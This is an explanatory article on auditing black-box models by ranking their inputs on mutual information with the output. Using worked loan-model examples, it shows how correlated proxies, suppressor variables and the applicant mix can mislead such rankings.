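# Ranking a black-box model's inputs by mutual information with its outputs, and the redundancy problem

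## What does it mean to rank a model's inputs by mutual information?

Mutual information measures how much a person learns about one variable, on average, by finding out the value of another. Researchers often use it to decide which columns of a dataset to keep when they build a predictive model. An auditor can also apply it to a finished model, by scoring each input by its mutual information with the model's output and sorting the inputs by score. The top inputs are supposed to matter most to the model's output.

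The method suits black-box models, where an outsider can observe the inputs and outputs but not the internal workings. Some of these models are trade secrets, and others are too large for anyone to follow.

Julius Adebayo's 2016 MIT master's thesis, *FairML*, describes the kind of auditor who might want such a ranking. An analyst at a US consumer regulator receives complaints from people who were turned down for loans and believe the bank discriminates by race or gender. The bank decides with a neural network of ten layers and a million parameters, and the analyst is not an expert in neural networks. The best test would be to submit loan applications that differ only in race or gender and compare the bank's decisions, but Adebayo points out that such experiments are difficult, costly and sometimes impossible.

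The analyst may instead have a table with a row for each past applicant, a column for each input to the model, and a final column for the model's output. The analyst wants to learn from this table alone which inputs matter to the model's output. Below, X1, X2 and so on stand for the inputs and Q for the output.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone sees its value. For an output Q that takes the value q with probability p(q), it is

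H(Q) = −Σ p(q) log₂ p(q).

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that approves half of all applicants has an output entropy of 1 bit. If it approves 90% of them, the entropy falls to 0.469 bits, because a guess of "approved" is usually right. If it approves everyone, the entropy is zero.

Knowing an input X may remove some of this uncertainty. What remains, averaged over the values of X, is the conditional entropy H(Q|X). Mutual information is the difference between the two:

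I(X;Q) = H(Q) − H(Q|X) = Σ p(x,q) log₂ [ p(x,q) / (p(x) p(q)) ].

The second form compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if X and Q were independent. In that case, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when X and Q are independent.

Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information also captures nonlinear relationships. Suppose a model approves middle-aged applicants and refuses the young and the old. The correlation between age and approval could be close to zero, while the mutual information would be well above zero.

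Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Q) equals I(Q;X), and a high score does not show that X drives Q. For discrete variables, the score also cannot exceed the entropy of either one. A flag set for 1% of applicants has an entropy of only 0.081 bits, so it can score no higher than that, even if the model refuses every applicant who has it.

For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. If a continuous output is an exact function of a continuous input, their mutual information is infinite. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scoring the inputs of black-box models, excludes such cases by assuming that the information in the inputs under study is finite.

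### A loan model worked by hand

Take a model that approves a loan exactly when an income flag, X1, equals 1. Half of the applicants have the flag. The output therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, and the flag removes all of it:

I(X1;Q) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The table also holds a second flag, X2, which records whether the applicant owns a home. At either income level, X2 agrees with the income flag, X1, in 90% of cases. The model does not use X2, but since Q is a copy of X1, X2 also agrees with the decision in 90% of cases. The joint probabilities are as follows.

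| Home flag | Refused (Q = 0) | Approved (Q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X2 = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X2 = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the home flag and the decision were independent, each cell would hold 0.25. The two cells where they agree contribute 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or 0.763. The two where they disagree contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or −0.232. The sum is

I(X2;Q) = 0.531 bits.

Changing an applicant's home flag has no effect on the decision if the income flag stays the same. But an auditor who saw scores of 1 for income and 0.531 for home ownership might conclude that home ownership matters about half as much as income.

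The home flag's score is calculated correctly. Someone who knew only whether an applicant owned a home could guess the decision correctly nine times out of ten, and the score reflects that. The flag is a proxy, which means it carries information about another input and, through that input, about the output.

### Conditional mutual information and the chain rule

To see what the home flag adds once the income flag is known, the auditor needs conditional mutual information. This is the average reduction in uncertainty about Q from learning X, for someone who already knows Z:

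I(X;Q|Z) = H(Q|Z) − H(Q|X,Z) = Σ p(x,q,z) log₂ [ p(q|x,z) / p(q|z) ].

In the loan example, the income flag alone determines the decision, so I(X2;Q|X1) is zero. Knowing only the home flag leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the decision. The income flag removes all of it, so I(X1;Q|X2) is 0.469 bits.

The chain rule connects these quantities to the information that both flags carry together:

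I(X1,X2;Q) = I(X1;Q) + I(X2;Q|X1) = I(X2;Q) + I(X1;Q|X2).

With the numbers filled in, this is 1 + 0 = 0.531 + 0.469. Both orders give a total of 1 bit, but home ownership contributes nothing if the auditor counts income first and 0.531 bits if the auditor counts home ownership first.

The rule extends to longer lists of inputs, with each new term conditional on all the inputs before it. The marginal ranking scores each input without this conditioning, as if it came first. The two scores in the example therefore add up to 1.531 bits, although the output contains only 1 bit of information, so an auditor should not read them as shares of a whole.

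Conditioning can also raise a score. Some inputs carry no information about the output on their own but a good deal in combination, so the marginal ranking can score an input too low as well as too high.

### The procedure

The ranking itself takes three steps.

1. Collect pairs of inputs and outputs from a single, unchanged version of the model.
2. For each input Xi, estimate I(Xi;Q) from the column for Xi and the column for Q, ignoring all the others.
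3. Sort the inputs from the highest score to the lowest.

When the variables have only a few values, the auditor carries out the second step by counting the rows for each pair of values, dividing by the total and putting the proportions into the formula. Continuous variables need a more complex estimator, and any estimate from a limited number of rows will contain some error.

The procedure takes little computation. Ranking twenty inputs takes twenty calculations, each using one input column and the output column, and the auditor never has to run the model. Other methods also start from a table of inputs and model outputs. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025), for instance, also produces a single overall ranking, but uses a different score.

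Two choices in the first step can change the result. One is whose records go into the table, because the scores describe the model together with a particular group of applicants. For the same model, the home flag would score zero in a city where home ownership had no connection with income, and 0.919 bits in a city where the two flags agreed in 99% of cases.

The other choice is which output to record. Many models compute a score and then turn it into a decision. Suppose a model gives two points for the income flag and one point for an unrelated flag that half of the applicants have, and approves anyone with two points or more. An auditor who records the points can work out both flags from the total, so the flags tie at 1 bit each, although the income flag is worth twice as many points. An auditor who records only the decision finds 1 bit for the income flag and zero for the other. Reducing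 a detailed output to a simpler one can remove information about an input but cannot add any, and Sengupta and colleagues caution that this simplification may change the scores their method produces.

### The model's output and the true outcome

The same three steps also work if the final column records what actually happened, such as whether the borrower repaid, instead of the model's output. Feature selection usually works this way, because someone about to build a model wants to find the columns that help predict the outcome. The scores then measure how strongly each input is related to the real outcome, rather than to the model's output.

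The two rankings can be opposites. Suppose the loan model that approves on income alone is also given a flag for whether the applicant repaid an earlier loan. Half of the applicants have this flag, and it is independent of income. Actual repayment agrees with the flag in 80% of cases and is unrelated to income. The history flag then scores 0.278 bits against repayment and the income flag scores zero, while against the model's decision the income flag scores 1 bit and the history flag scores zero. The model is a bad one because it ignores the input that predicts repayment. A lender choosing inputs for a better model should use the scores against repayment, while an auditor asking what the present model does should use the scores against its decision.

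If a model always returns the same output for the same inputs, all its inputs together leave no uncertainty about the output, and I(X1,…,Xk;Q) equals H(Q) when the output is a decision. An auditor who has every input can therefore account for all of the uncertainty in the model's decision. Someone forecasting repayment can rarely do the same, because borrowers fall ill or lose their jobs, and the table may have no column that records this.

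Papers on the subject do not always distinguish between the two targets, true outcomes and model predictions. Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, define the output column as holding either one. They then contrast mutual information, as a measure of general dependence, with their own measure, which they call model-aware because it works on the model's outputs. But whether a measure is model-aware in this sense depends on what the output column holds, so mutual information computed against the model's outputs is model-aware too.

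In *MCIR*, Sengupta and colleagues state more clearly that their scores measure statistical dependence between the inputs and the model's output, and that readers should not interpret them as causal effects on the true outcome.

### The proposal in the FairML thesis

The thesis that introduced FairML, a toolbox for auditing predictive models, briefly describes the marginal ranking. Adebayo notes that an analyst can rank a model's inputs by their mutual information with its output, and infers that inputs with high scores are more significant to the model. A footnote specifies that the target is the black box's output.

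Adebayo writes that the ranking "does not take into account dependencies among input variables." If two inputs have high mutual information with each other, both are likely to have high mutual information with the output, even though only one of them may be significant to the model. A high score therefore doesn't establish that an input is significant, as the income and home flags show.

Adebayo's FairML toolbox replaces the plain ranking with a modified version called minimum redundancy, maximum relevance (mRMR), which subtracts an input's overlap with the inputs already chosen. The toolbox also includes three methods of other kinds. In the thesis, Adebayo tests all four on simulated models and on a bank's credit models. A follow-up paper, *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models* (2016), presents one of the other three methods, which transforms the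 input data to remove the linear influence of one input at a time.

The thesis is ten years old and mainly of historical interest. It states the idea and its weakness on the same page but does not test the plain ranking. The weakness remains, and Sengupta and colleagues repeat in their paper on the correlation impact ratio that mutual information may favour inputs that are correlated with the output but redundant.

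The objection is a particular problem for Adebayo's intended use. US regulators often look for unintended discrimination by comparing outcomes. Under one rule of thumb, a lender must answer a claim of discrimination if its approval rate for one group is below 80% of its rate for another. Adebayo considers such tests inadequate for predictive models because they examine a model's results without showing how it weighs its inputs, which the ranking is meant to show.

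The marginal ranking does not fill that gap. Suppose X2 in the loan example records membership of a protected group instead of home ownership. The model approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and X2 scores 0.531 bits. The score would be zero only if the two approval rates were equal, so it measures a difference in outcomes, much as the 80% rule does. That difference may well be unlawful, but an auditor who finds gender near the top of the ranking still does not know whether the model uses gender or something else that differs between men and women.

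## What does the ranking detect when the inputs are independent?

The home flag in the loan example scored 0.531 bits only because home ownership was correlated with income. When the inputs are independent, an unused input cannot get a score this way, and the marginal ranking is most reliable. It can still miss inputs that the model uses, and its scores depend on who is in the table and how the output is recorded.

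### A positive score proves use

Assume that each input is independent of all the others taken together, and that the output depends on nothing outside the table except, perhaps, random noise unrelated to the inputs. The output is then

Q = f(X1, …, Xk, N),

where N is the noise. A model that always returns the same output for the same inputs has no N.

Suppose the model does not use the input Xi. Changing Xi then never changes Q while everything else stays fixed, so Q is a function of the other inputs and the noise alone. Call these, taken together, W. Since Xi is independent of W,

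I(Xi;Q) ≤ I(Xi;W) = 0.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) prove both steps in their textbook, *Information Theory*. The inequality holds because a function of W cannot carry more information about Xi than W does. The equality holds because independent variables have zero mutual information. An unused input therefore scores zero, so the model must use any input with a positive score.

The assumption about outside information matters as much as the independence of the inputs. Suppose a loan officer looks at each applicant's address and overrides some of the model's refusals, and the table records the final decision. The address column could then score above zero even though the model ignores it.

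The proof also concerns the true score, and an estimate can come out above zero by chance.

### The scores no longer count anything twice

In the loan example, the two scores added up to more than the entropy of the output. Independent inputs rule this out. For two inputs, the chain rule gives

I(X2;Q|X1) = I(X2;Q,X1) − I(X2;X1).

The last term is zero because the inputs are independent. The term before it is at least I(X2;Q), because learning X1 as well as Q cannot reduce what a person knows about X2. Knowing the first input therefore never lowers the score of the second. The same argument works for each further input, so

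I(X1;Q) + … + I(Xk;Q) ≤ I(X1,…,Xk;Q).

If the output is a decision, the right-hand side cannot exceed the decision's entropy. An auditor can therefore conclude that the inputs are not independent if the true scores add up to more than this entropy, but a smaller total does not show that the inputs are independent.

The scores of independent inputs can add up to less than the information the inputs carry jointly. For example, a model might approve only applicants who have both of two independent flags, each held by half of the applicants. It approves a quarter of them, so the decision has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Each flag scores 0.311 bits, for a total of 0.623. The remaining 0.189 bits appear only when the auditor looks at both flags at once.

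Polyanskiy and Wu show that the two sides are equal only if the inputs remain independent once the output is known. Here they do not, because any refused applicant who has the first flag must lack the second.

### Relationships that correlation misses

If Q = X1² and X1 is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the correlation between X1 and Q is zero, because positive and negative values of X1 cancel out. But X1 determines Q, so their mutual information equals the entropy of Q, which is 0.918 bits. Any X1 that is symmetric about zero also gives zero correlation and positive mutual information, as long as its square varies and the correlation is defined.

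*Nonlinear input feature reduction for data-based physical modeling* (Beneddine, 2022) gives a more complicated example, in which the output is (q + 3) cos(2πq) and q is a combination of two measured quantities. With the noise removed, q determines the output exactly, yet the correlation between them is only 0.04. An analyst who screened inputs by correlation would discard the one variable needed to predict the output.

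An input can also affect the spread of the output without affecting its average. Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, test their method on a function that includes the product of two sine waves, each driven by a different input. The product averages zero at every value of the first input, but at some values it is always zero and at others it ranges from −1 to 1. The first input therefore has zero correlation with the product but positive mutual information with it.

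Global sensitivity analysis studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) explains that some methods in the field divide up the variance of the output, while others compare the whole distribution of the output with its distribution once an input is known. Mutual information is of the second kind, and averages the comparison over the values of the input.

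Correlation does have one advantage over mutual information. Its sign shows whether the output tends to rise or fall as the input increases, which a score of 0.918 bits can't show.

### Rescaling an input changes nothing

Income has the same true score whether an auditor records it in dollars, in thousands of dollars or as a logarithm. A function of X carries no more information about the output than X does. If the function is one-to-one, the auditor can recover X from it, so it also carries no less, and the two scores are equal. Sorting incomes into a few broad bands is not one-to-one and can lower the score. A correlation coefficient generally changes even when incomes are only converted to logarithms.

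Relabelling the output also leaves every score unchanged, which explains the earlier tie between an income flag worth two points and an unrelated flag worth one. Their total can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives the total from a model in which income is worth one point and the other flag two. Each flag has the same score under both models, so mutual information cannot show which flag is worth more points.

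### Used inputs that score zero

A positive score proves that the model uses an input, but the model may also use an input that scores zero. Suppose each of two flags applies independently to half of the applicants, and a model approves those with exactly one flag. This rule is called exclusive or, written Q = X1 XOR X2.

| First flag | Second flag | Decision | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
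| 0 | 0 | Refused | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | Approved | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | Approved | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | Refused | 25% |

Half of the applicants with the first flag get approved, and so do half of those without it. The first flag therefore scores zero, and so does the second, although together they carry the full 1 bit of information about approval. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), which studies how systems leak secrets, uses the same rule to show that two observations can together reveal a secret bit when neither reveals anything alone.

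Scoring pairs of inputs would catch this case. With twenty inputs there are 190 pairs, which is manageable. But a model could also approve applicants who have an odd number of flags out of three, and then every pair scores zero. Catching that rule would require scoring groups of three, of which there are 1,140. There are more than a million groups of all sizes.

The same rule shows why checking that the inputs are pairwise independent is not enough. Suppose we add a third column, X3, that equals 1 when exactly one of the first two flags is 1. Any two of the three columns are independent, but together they determine the third. If the model still uses only X1 and X2, then X3 matches every decision and scores 1 bit, while the two inputs that the model uses each score zero.

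An input that works together with others scores exactly zero only if its effects balance precisely, and most such inputs also carry some information on their own. Ittner and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude, which a model must combine to predict elevation. Latitude alone still helps a little, because a thick ice sheet raises the surface near the South Pole.

An input that never varies also scores zero. Suppose a model refuses everyone who lives outside one state, and all the applicants in the table live in that state. The residence column has no entropy, so its mutual information with the decision is zero, and the auditor would learn nothing about the rule from this table.

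### The mix of applicants can decide the order

Less extreme differences in the data matter too. The model that approves applicants who have both flags treats the two flags identically. But if half of the applicants have the first flag and 90% have the second, the first scores 0.758 bits and the second 0.093, because nearly everyone has the second flag and so the first decides most cases. Swapping the proportions reverses the ranking.

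The exclusive-or model's scores are just as sensitive to how common each flag is. If 90% of applicants have the second flag and half still have the first, the first flag's score rises from zero to 0.531 bits, while the second flag's score stays at zero.

Polyanskiy and Wu describe mutual information as depending on the distribution of the input and the distribution of the output for each value of the input. In an audit, the model alone does not determine either distribution. The second depends on both the model and how the other inputs vary, as the 90% examples show.

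### A decision carries less information than the score behind it

An input's score cannot exceed the entropy of the output, so if a model approves only 1% of applicants, no input can score above 0.081 bits, however strongly it affects the result.

The score behind a decision may carry far more information about the inputs than the decision does. Suppose a lender rates each applicant's income and repayment history from 0 to 9. The two ratings are independent, and each value is equally common. The model computes a score by multiplying the income rating by ten and adding the history rating, and it approves only applicants who score 99.

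| Output recorded | Entropy of output | Score of each rating | Share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from 0 to 99 | 6.64 bits | 3.32 bits | 50% |
| Approved or refused | 0.081 bits | 0.034 bits | 42% |

Each rating scores about a hundred times lower against the decision than against the total. Nobody with an income rating below 9 can get a loan from this lender, but an auditor who saw income's score of 0.034 bits might conclude that income hardly matters. Dividing each score by the entropy of the output makes the scores easier to read but does not change the ranking.

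### Deterministic models and infinite information

Recording the number instead of the decision can make the mutual information infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for deep networks whose input and output are both continuous. If we divide the output's range into 1,024 equally likely bands, the inputs determine which band the output falls in, so they carry at least 10 bits of information about it. Doubling the number of bands raises that minimum to 11 bits, and we can keep doubling without limit.

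The score of a single input usually stays finite, because the other inputs blur the relationship. Let Q = 2X1 + X2, where both inputs are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. When an input and an output are jointly normal with correlation ρ, Polyanskiy and Wu derive the formula

I(X;Q) = ½ log₂ [1 / (1 − ρ²)].

Here ρ² is 0.8 for X1 and 0.2 for X2, so the scores are 1.161 and 0.161 bits. The ranking is still sensible, but the auditor cannot express the scores as shares of the total because the joint information is infinite.

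The ranking sometimes cannot separate an input that the model uses for almost everyone from one that it uses for almost no one. Suppose X1 and X2 are continuous, and a model returns X1 for 99% of applicants and X2 for the other 1%, with a flag to determine which. Both X1 and X2 have infinite scores. X2 equals the output exactly for 1% of applicants, which is enough to make its average information about the output infinite.

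Sengupta and colleagues assume that the inputs under study carry finite information. This assumption fails here too, as it does for any deterministic model with a continuous output if the inputs under study include every input the model uses.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the score cannot be infinite in practice. *GILBO* (2018) calculates that storing a number between −1 and 1 in a common 32-bit format preserves 26 bits of information about it. But a joint score near that limit would reflect the storage format more than the model. Finite data causes a similar problem. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) warns that mutual information can become constant or uninformative for deterministic networks on finite data. If 1,000 applicants all have different incomes and different outputs, an auditor who treats every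 value as its own category will find 9.97 bits for income, whether or not the model uses it.

The auditor can group the output into bins, but the mutual information estimate then depends on their width. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of attempts to measure information inside neural networks, shows that the estimates fall close to zero when the bins are so wide that one contains most of the data.

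Adding random noise to the output also makes the information finite, but the amount again depends on the auditor's choice of noise. If Q is a copy of a standard normal input, adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a score of 3.33 bits. Halving that standard deviation raises the score to 4.32 bits.

A yes/no decision avoids the problem because its entropy is at most 1 bit. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) makes the same point about deterministic networks that map their inputs to just two values. However, an auditor who uses the decision instead of the number behind it loses detail.

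## How do redundant inputs mislead the ranking?

When the inputs are independent, the model must use any input with a positive score. Inputs in real tables are rarely independent. Adebayo points out that insurers, banks and employers hold data on age, gender, education and socio-economic status, which are all highly correlated. In such a table, an input the model doesn't use can get a positive score solely because it is correlated with one the model does use.

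### An unused input outranks a used one

A small model with normally distributed inputs gives exact numbers. It has three inputs:

- X1 follows the standard normal distribution.
- X2 = 0.9 X1 + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.19, so that X2 also has a variance of 1.
- X3 follows the standard normal distribution and is independent of X1 and X2.

The output is

Q = X1 + 0.5 X3 + N,

where N is normal noise with a variance of 0.25. All the noise terms are independent of each other and of X1 and X3. We can think of X1 as an applicant's income, X2 as the value of the applicant's car and X3 as the length of the repayment record, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. N could be a random element in the model, or noise that the auditor added to keep the scores finite. The model never uses X2.

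The score of a normal input depends only on its correlation with the output. A normal variable with variance σ² has a differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy, of ½ ln(2πeσ²). If X and Q are jointly normal with correlation ρ, learning X shrinks the variance of Q from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²), whatever value X turns out to have. Subtracting the second entropy from the first leaves

I(X;Q) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

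This is the formula from the previous section with natural logarithms, so the scores are in nats.

Q has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Its covariances with X1, X2 and X3 are 1, 0.9 and 0.5, respectively. Squaring each covariance and dividing by 1.5 gives the squared correlations.

| Input | Weight in the model | Squared correlation with Q | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.549 |
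| X2 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.388 |
| X3 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.091 |

The unused input, X2, ranks second, with more than four times the score of X3. Yet raising an applicant's X3 by one unit raises the output by half a unit, while changing X2 alone doesn't affect the output. An auditor who trusted the ranking would report that the lender gives a lot of weight to cars and very little to repayment records.

These are the true scores, so collecting more data would not help. The error also does not depend on the unusually high correlation of 0.9. If X2 has a correlation of r with X1, its squared correlation with Q is r²/1.5, and X3's is 0.25/1.5. X2 therefore outranks X3 whenever r is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

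The threshold is the ratio of the two weights in the model, and noise in the output does not affect it. If X3 had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, any proxy with a correlation above 0.1 with X1 would outrank it. Proxies therefore outrank inputs with modest weights most easily, and an auditor looking for discrimination may care about such an input.

### A proxy for one input cannot outrank that input

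X2 could not have overtaken X1 at any correlation. Once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about Q, because X2 is just 0.9 X1 plus unrelated noise. The three variables therefore form a Markov chain, written Q → X1 → X2. The arrows show which variables carry information about which others, not what causes what.

The chain rule then gives the result in two lines:

I(X1,X2;Q) = I(X1;Q) + I(X2;Q|X1) = I(X1;Q) + 0

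I(X1,X2;Q) = I(X2;Q) + I(X1;Q|X2) ≥ I(X2;Q).

So I(X2;Q) ≤ I(X1;Q) by the data processing inequality. The previous section used this inequality for functions of a variable, but it also holds for random processing, according to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). The two scores are equal only if X1 adds no information about the output once X2 is known. Makur and Zheng (2015) state this condition for a family of information measures in *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences*.

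Makur and Zheng also discuss how far the proxy's score must fall. When X1 and X2 are jointly normal, the proxy X2 can score at most r² times as much as X1. Here r² is 0.81, so X2 could have scored at most 0.445 nats, and it scored 0.388. The limit applies to any model, including a nonlinear one, for which X2 adds no information about the output once X1 is known.

The same paper gives a limit of (1 − 2p)² for two evenly split flags that disagree with probability p. In the loan example, p is 0.1 for the income and home flags, so the limit is 0.64 bits. The home flag's score of 0.531 bits is below this limit.

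An auditor can use the limit as a test. If X1 and X2 are jointly normal and X2 scores more than r² times the score of X1, then X2 cannot be only a proxy for X1. Either the model uses X2, or X2 is related to something else that affects the output. If X2 scores below the limit, the auditor can't tell whether it is only a proxy.

The test does not apply to every kind of data. Erkip and Cover claimed that a similar limit holds for any pair of variables if ordinary correlation is replaced with maximal correlation (the highest correlation between any functions of the two variables). *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (2013) disproves the claim with a counterexample and finds the correct constant, which can be larger. The plain inequality, without the fraction, always holds.

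If every unused input were a proxy for just one used input, no proxy would score higher than the input it stands in for, so a used input would always rank first or tie for first. The lower ranks would still be unreliable, as X2 and X3 show.

### An unused summary can come first

Some columns carry information about several used inputs at once. A credit bureau's rating, for example, might combine income and repayment history in much the same way as the lender's own model does. Suppose the table also includes

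X4 = X1 + 0.5 X3 + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 0.05 and is independent of everything else. The model does not use X4. Its variance is 1.3 and its covariance with Q is 1.25, so its squared correlation with Q is 1.25²/(1.3 × 1.5), or 0.801. Its score is 0.808 nats, well above the 0.549 of X1.

With all four columns in the table, the ranking is X4, X1, X2, X3. The model doesn't use X4 or X2, but they rank first and third, so an auditor might conclude that the lender mainly follows the bureau's rating.

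This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which now applies to X1 and X3 as a pair. Together they carry ½ ln(1.5/0.25) = 0.896 nats about the output, so an unused input connected to the output only through them can score at most 0.896. Each scores less than that alone, so an unused input that summarizes both can score higher than either.

The summary does not have to be very accurate. X4 outranks X1 as long as the variance of X4's noise is below 0.3125, which is more than the variance of the noise in the model's output.

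A redundant input doesn't have to be a deliberate summary. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulate a response that is the sum of two inputs and some noise. Three other inputs don't affect the response, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with both inputs that do. The researchers train random forests, which combine many decision trees, and measure how much each input helps the trees separate high responses from low ones.

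The two real inputs rank highest when they also have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. When that correlation is only 0.5, the three irrelevant inputs rank above them, on average over 1,000 runs.

Ranking by mutual information leads to the same mistake. If a model's output followed the formula in this simulation, each real input would score 0.609 nats and each irrelevant one 0.407 in the first case, but 0.413 and 0.511 in the second. The ranking reverses because each real input is less informative about the other half of the sum in the second case, while the irrelevant inputs still reflect both halves.

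### A used input can score zero

Correlation between inputs can also hide an input that the model uses. Keep X1 and X2 as before, but change the model to

Q = X1 − 0.9 X2 + N.

Raising X2 by one unit now lowers the output by 0.9 units. But applicants with a high X2 also tend to have a high X1, which raises the output by the same amount on average. The covariance between X2 and Q is therefore 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Because X2 and Q are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so X2's mutual information score is exactly zero.

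X1's score also falls, to 0.043 nats, although its weight in the model is still 1. Together the two inputs carry 0.283 nats of information about the output, most of which is available only to someone who knows both.

In the previous section's exclusive-or example, two independent inputs scored zero because the model combined them in an unusual way. Here the model only adds and subtracts. If its inputs were independent and normal, every input with a nonzero weight would get a positive score, so the zero score here comes entirely from the correlation between X1 and X2.

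Even an approximate cancellation can mislead an auditor. If the weight on X2 is between −0.8 and −1, X2 scores at most 0.011 nats, which would put it near the bottom of most rankings.

Combining inputs this way can be useful to a model because X1 − 0.9 X2 is the part of X1 that X2 cannot predict. For instance, a lender might compare an applicant's income with the typical income in the area. Statisticians call an input like X2 a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input, even though it has no relationship of its own with the target.

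Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model that predicts the disease may then need the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high for that age.

The statistical literature on variable screening contains more extreme cases. Screening discards most of a very large set of columns before a model is fitted, usually by ranking each column on its own. In *Conditional Sure Independence Screening*, Barut, Fan and Verhasselt (2012) construct a response from six of 2,000 normally distributed inputs, where every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5. Five of the six have a weight of 3, and the sixth has −7.5.

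The sixth input has by far the strongest effect, but its covariance with the response is 5 × 3 × 0.5 − 7.5 = 0. Each of the 1,994 unused inputs has a covariance of 3.75. A ranking by true mutual information would therefore put the sixth input last, behind every input that has no effect.

Screening does miss such inputs in simulations. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, rank 1,000 columns by their correlation with a response. The response depends on four of the columns but is uncorrelated with one of those four. At each of three sample sizes, their basic method failed to keep all four in any of 200 simulated datasets. *High-dimensional Variable Screening via Conditional Martingale Difference Divergence* (2022) tests a different one-at-a-time measure on a similar problem with 3,000 columns, and that measure also fails to detect the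 hidden input at all three levels of correlation tested.

### Does the model really "use" a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues question whether it makes sense to say that a model uses an input that is independent of its output. In one of their examples, X1 = Y − X2, where Y is the quantity to predict and is independent of X2. The best linear model adds the two inputs and recovers Y exactly, so its output is independent of X2. If someone changed X2 in the real world, X1 would change by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same.

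Whether X2 counts as used therefore depends on which other inputs may change with it. If all the others stay fixed, as in the earlier sections, the model uses X2, and a score of zero fails to show this. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines importance as a statistical association with the prediction target. Under that definition, a suppressor is unimportant and should score zero.

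Suppose that in a discrimination audit, X2 records a protected characteristic, and the model subtracts it from another input so that both groups get the same distribution of outputs. X2 then scores zero, which correctly reflects that the distribution does not differ between the groups. But the model still uses the characteristic, so an auditor who submitted two applications that differed only in X2 would get two different outputs.

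### Inputs that share information do not always score alike

Adebayo warned that two inputs that share much information are both likely to score high. In the first Gaussian model, X1 and X2 share 0.830 nats, and both score high. In the model with the suppressor, they share the same amount, but one scores 0.043 and the other scores zero.

For discrete variables there is an exact lower bound on how badly the second input can do:

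I(X2;Q) ≥ I(X1;X2) + I(X1;Q) − H(X1).

The proof needs two steps. First, X2 and Q together cannot carry more information about X1 than its entropy, so

I(X1;X2) + I(X1;Q|X2) ≤ H(X1).

Second, knowing X2 as well as X1 cannot reduce the total information about the output, so

I(X1;Q) ≤ I(X1,X2;Q) = I(X2;Q) + I(X1;Q|X2).

Replacing I(X1;Q|X2) in the second line with its upper limit from the first, H(X1) − I(X1;X2), and rearranging gives the bound.

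If the amount of information X1 shares with X2 and the amount it shares with Q add up to more than X1's entropy, X2 and Q must share at least the excess. In the loan example, this lower bound is 0.531 + 1 − 1 = 0.531 bits, which is exactly the home flag's score. Any other flag that shared 0.531 bits with income would have scored at least as high.

If the two amounts add up to no more than the entropy of X1, the bound gives no guarantee. Suppose X1 is a household category with four equally common values, which record whether the applicant owns a home and has a job, so home ownership and employment are independent. X2 records only home ownership, and the model approves everyone with a job.

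| Quantity | Value (bits) |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the household category, H(X1) | 2 |
| Shared by the category and home ownership, I(X1;X2) | 1 |
| Score of the category, I(X1;Q) | 1 |
| Lower bound on the score of home ownership | 0 |
| Actual score of home ownership, I(X2;Q) | 0 |

All of the information in X2 is also in the household category, which determines every decision. X2 still scores zero because the model uses the half of the category's information that X2 does not contain.

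The bound is useless for continuous inputs. Recording X1 in finer and finer bands raises the entropy of X1 without limit, while the information X1 shares with X2 and Q may stay finite, so the bound eventually becomes negative.

Normal variables have a bound of their own. If X1 has a correlation of r with X2 and s with Q, both positive, then the correlation between X2 and Q is at least

rs − √[(1 − r²)(1 − s²)].

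The first term is the correlation that comes from X1. The second covers the worst case, in which the part of X2 that X1 does not explain is perfectly negatively correlated with the part of Q that X1 does not explain. The result is positive only if r² + s² is greater than 1.

In the first Gaussian model, r² + s² is 0.81 + 0.667 = 1.477, which is above 1. Any input that is jointly normal with X1 and Q and has a correlation of 0.9 with X1 must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.483 with the output, and a score of at least 0.133 nats. X3 scores only 0.091 nats, so it would rank below every such input, whatever else that input was related to. In the suppressor model the sum is 0.892, which is below 1, so a score of zero is possible.

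Adebayo's claim is a sound warning when the inputs overlap heavily and one of them scores high. But an auditor can't infer from it that a low-scoring input has little in common with the top-ranked ones.

### Counting the same information several times

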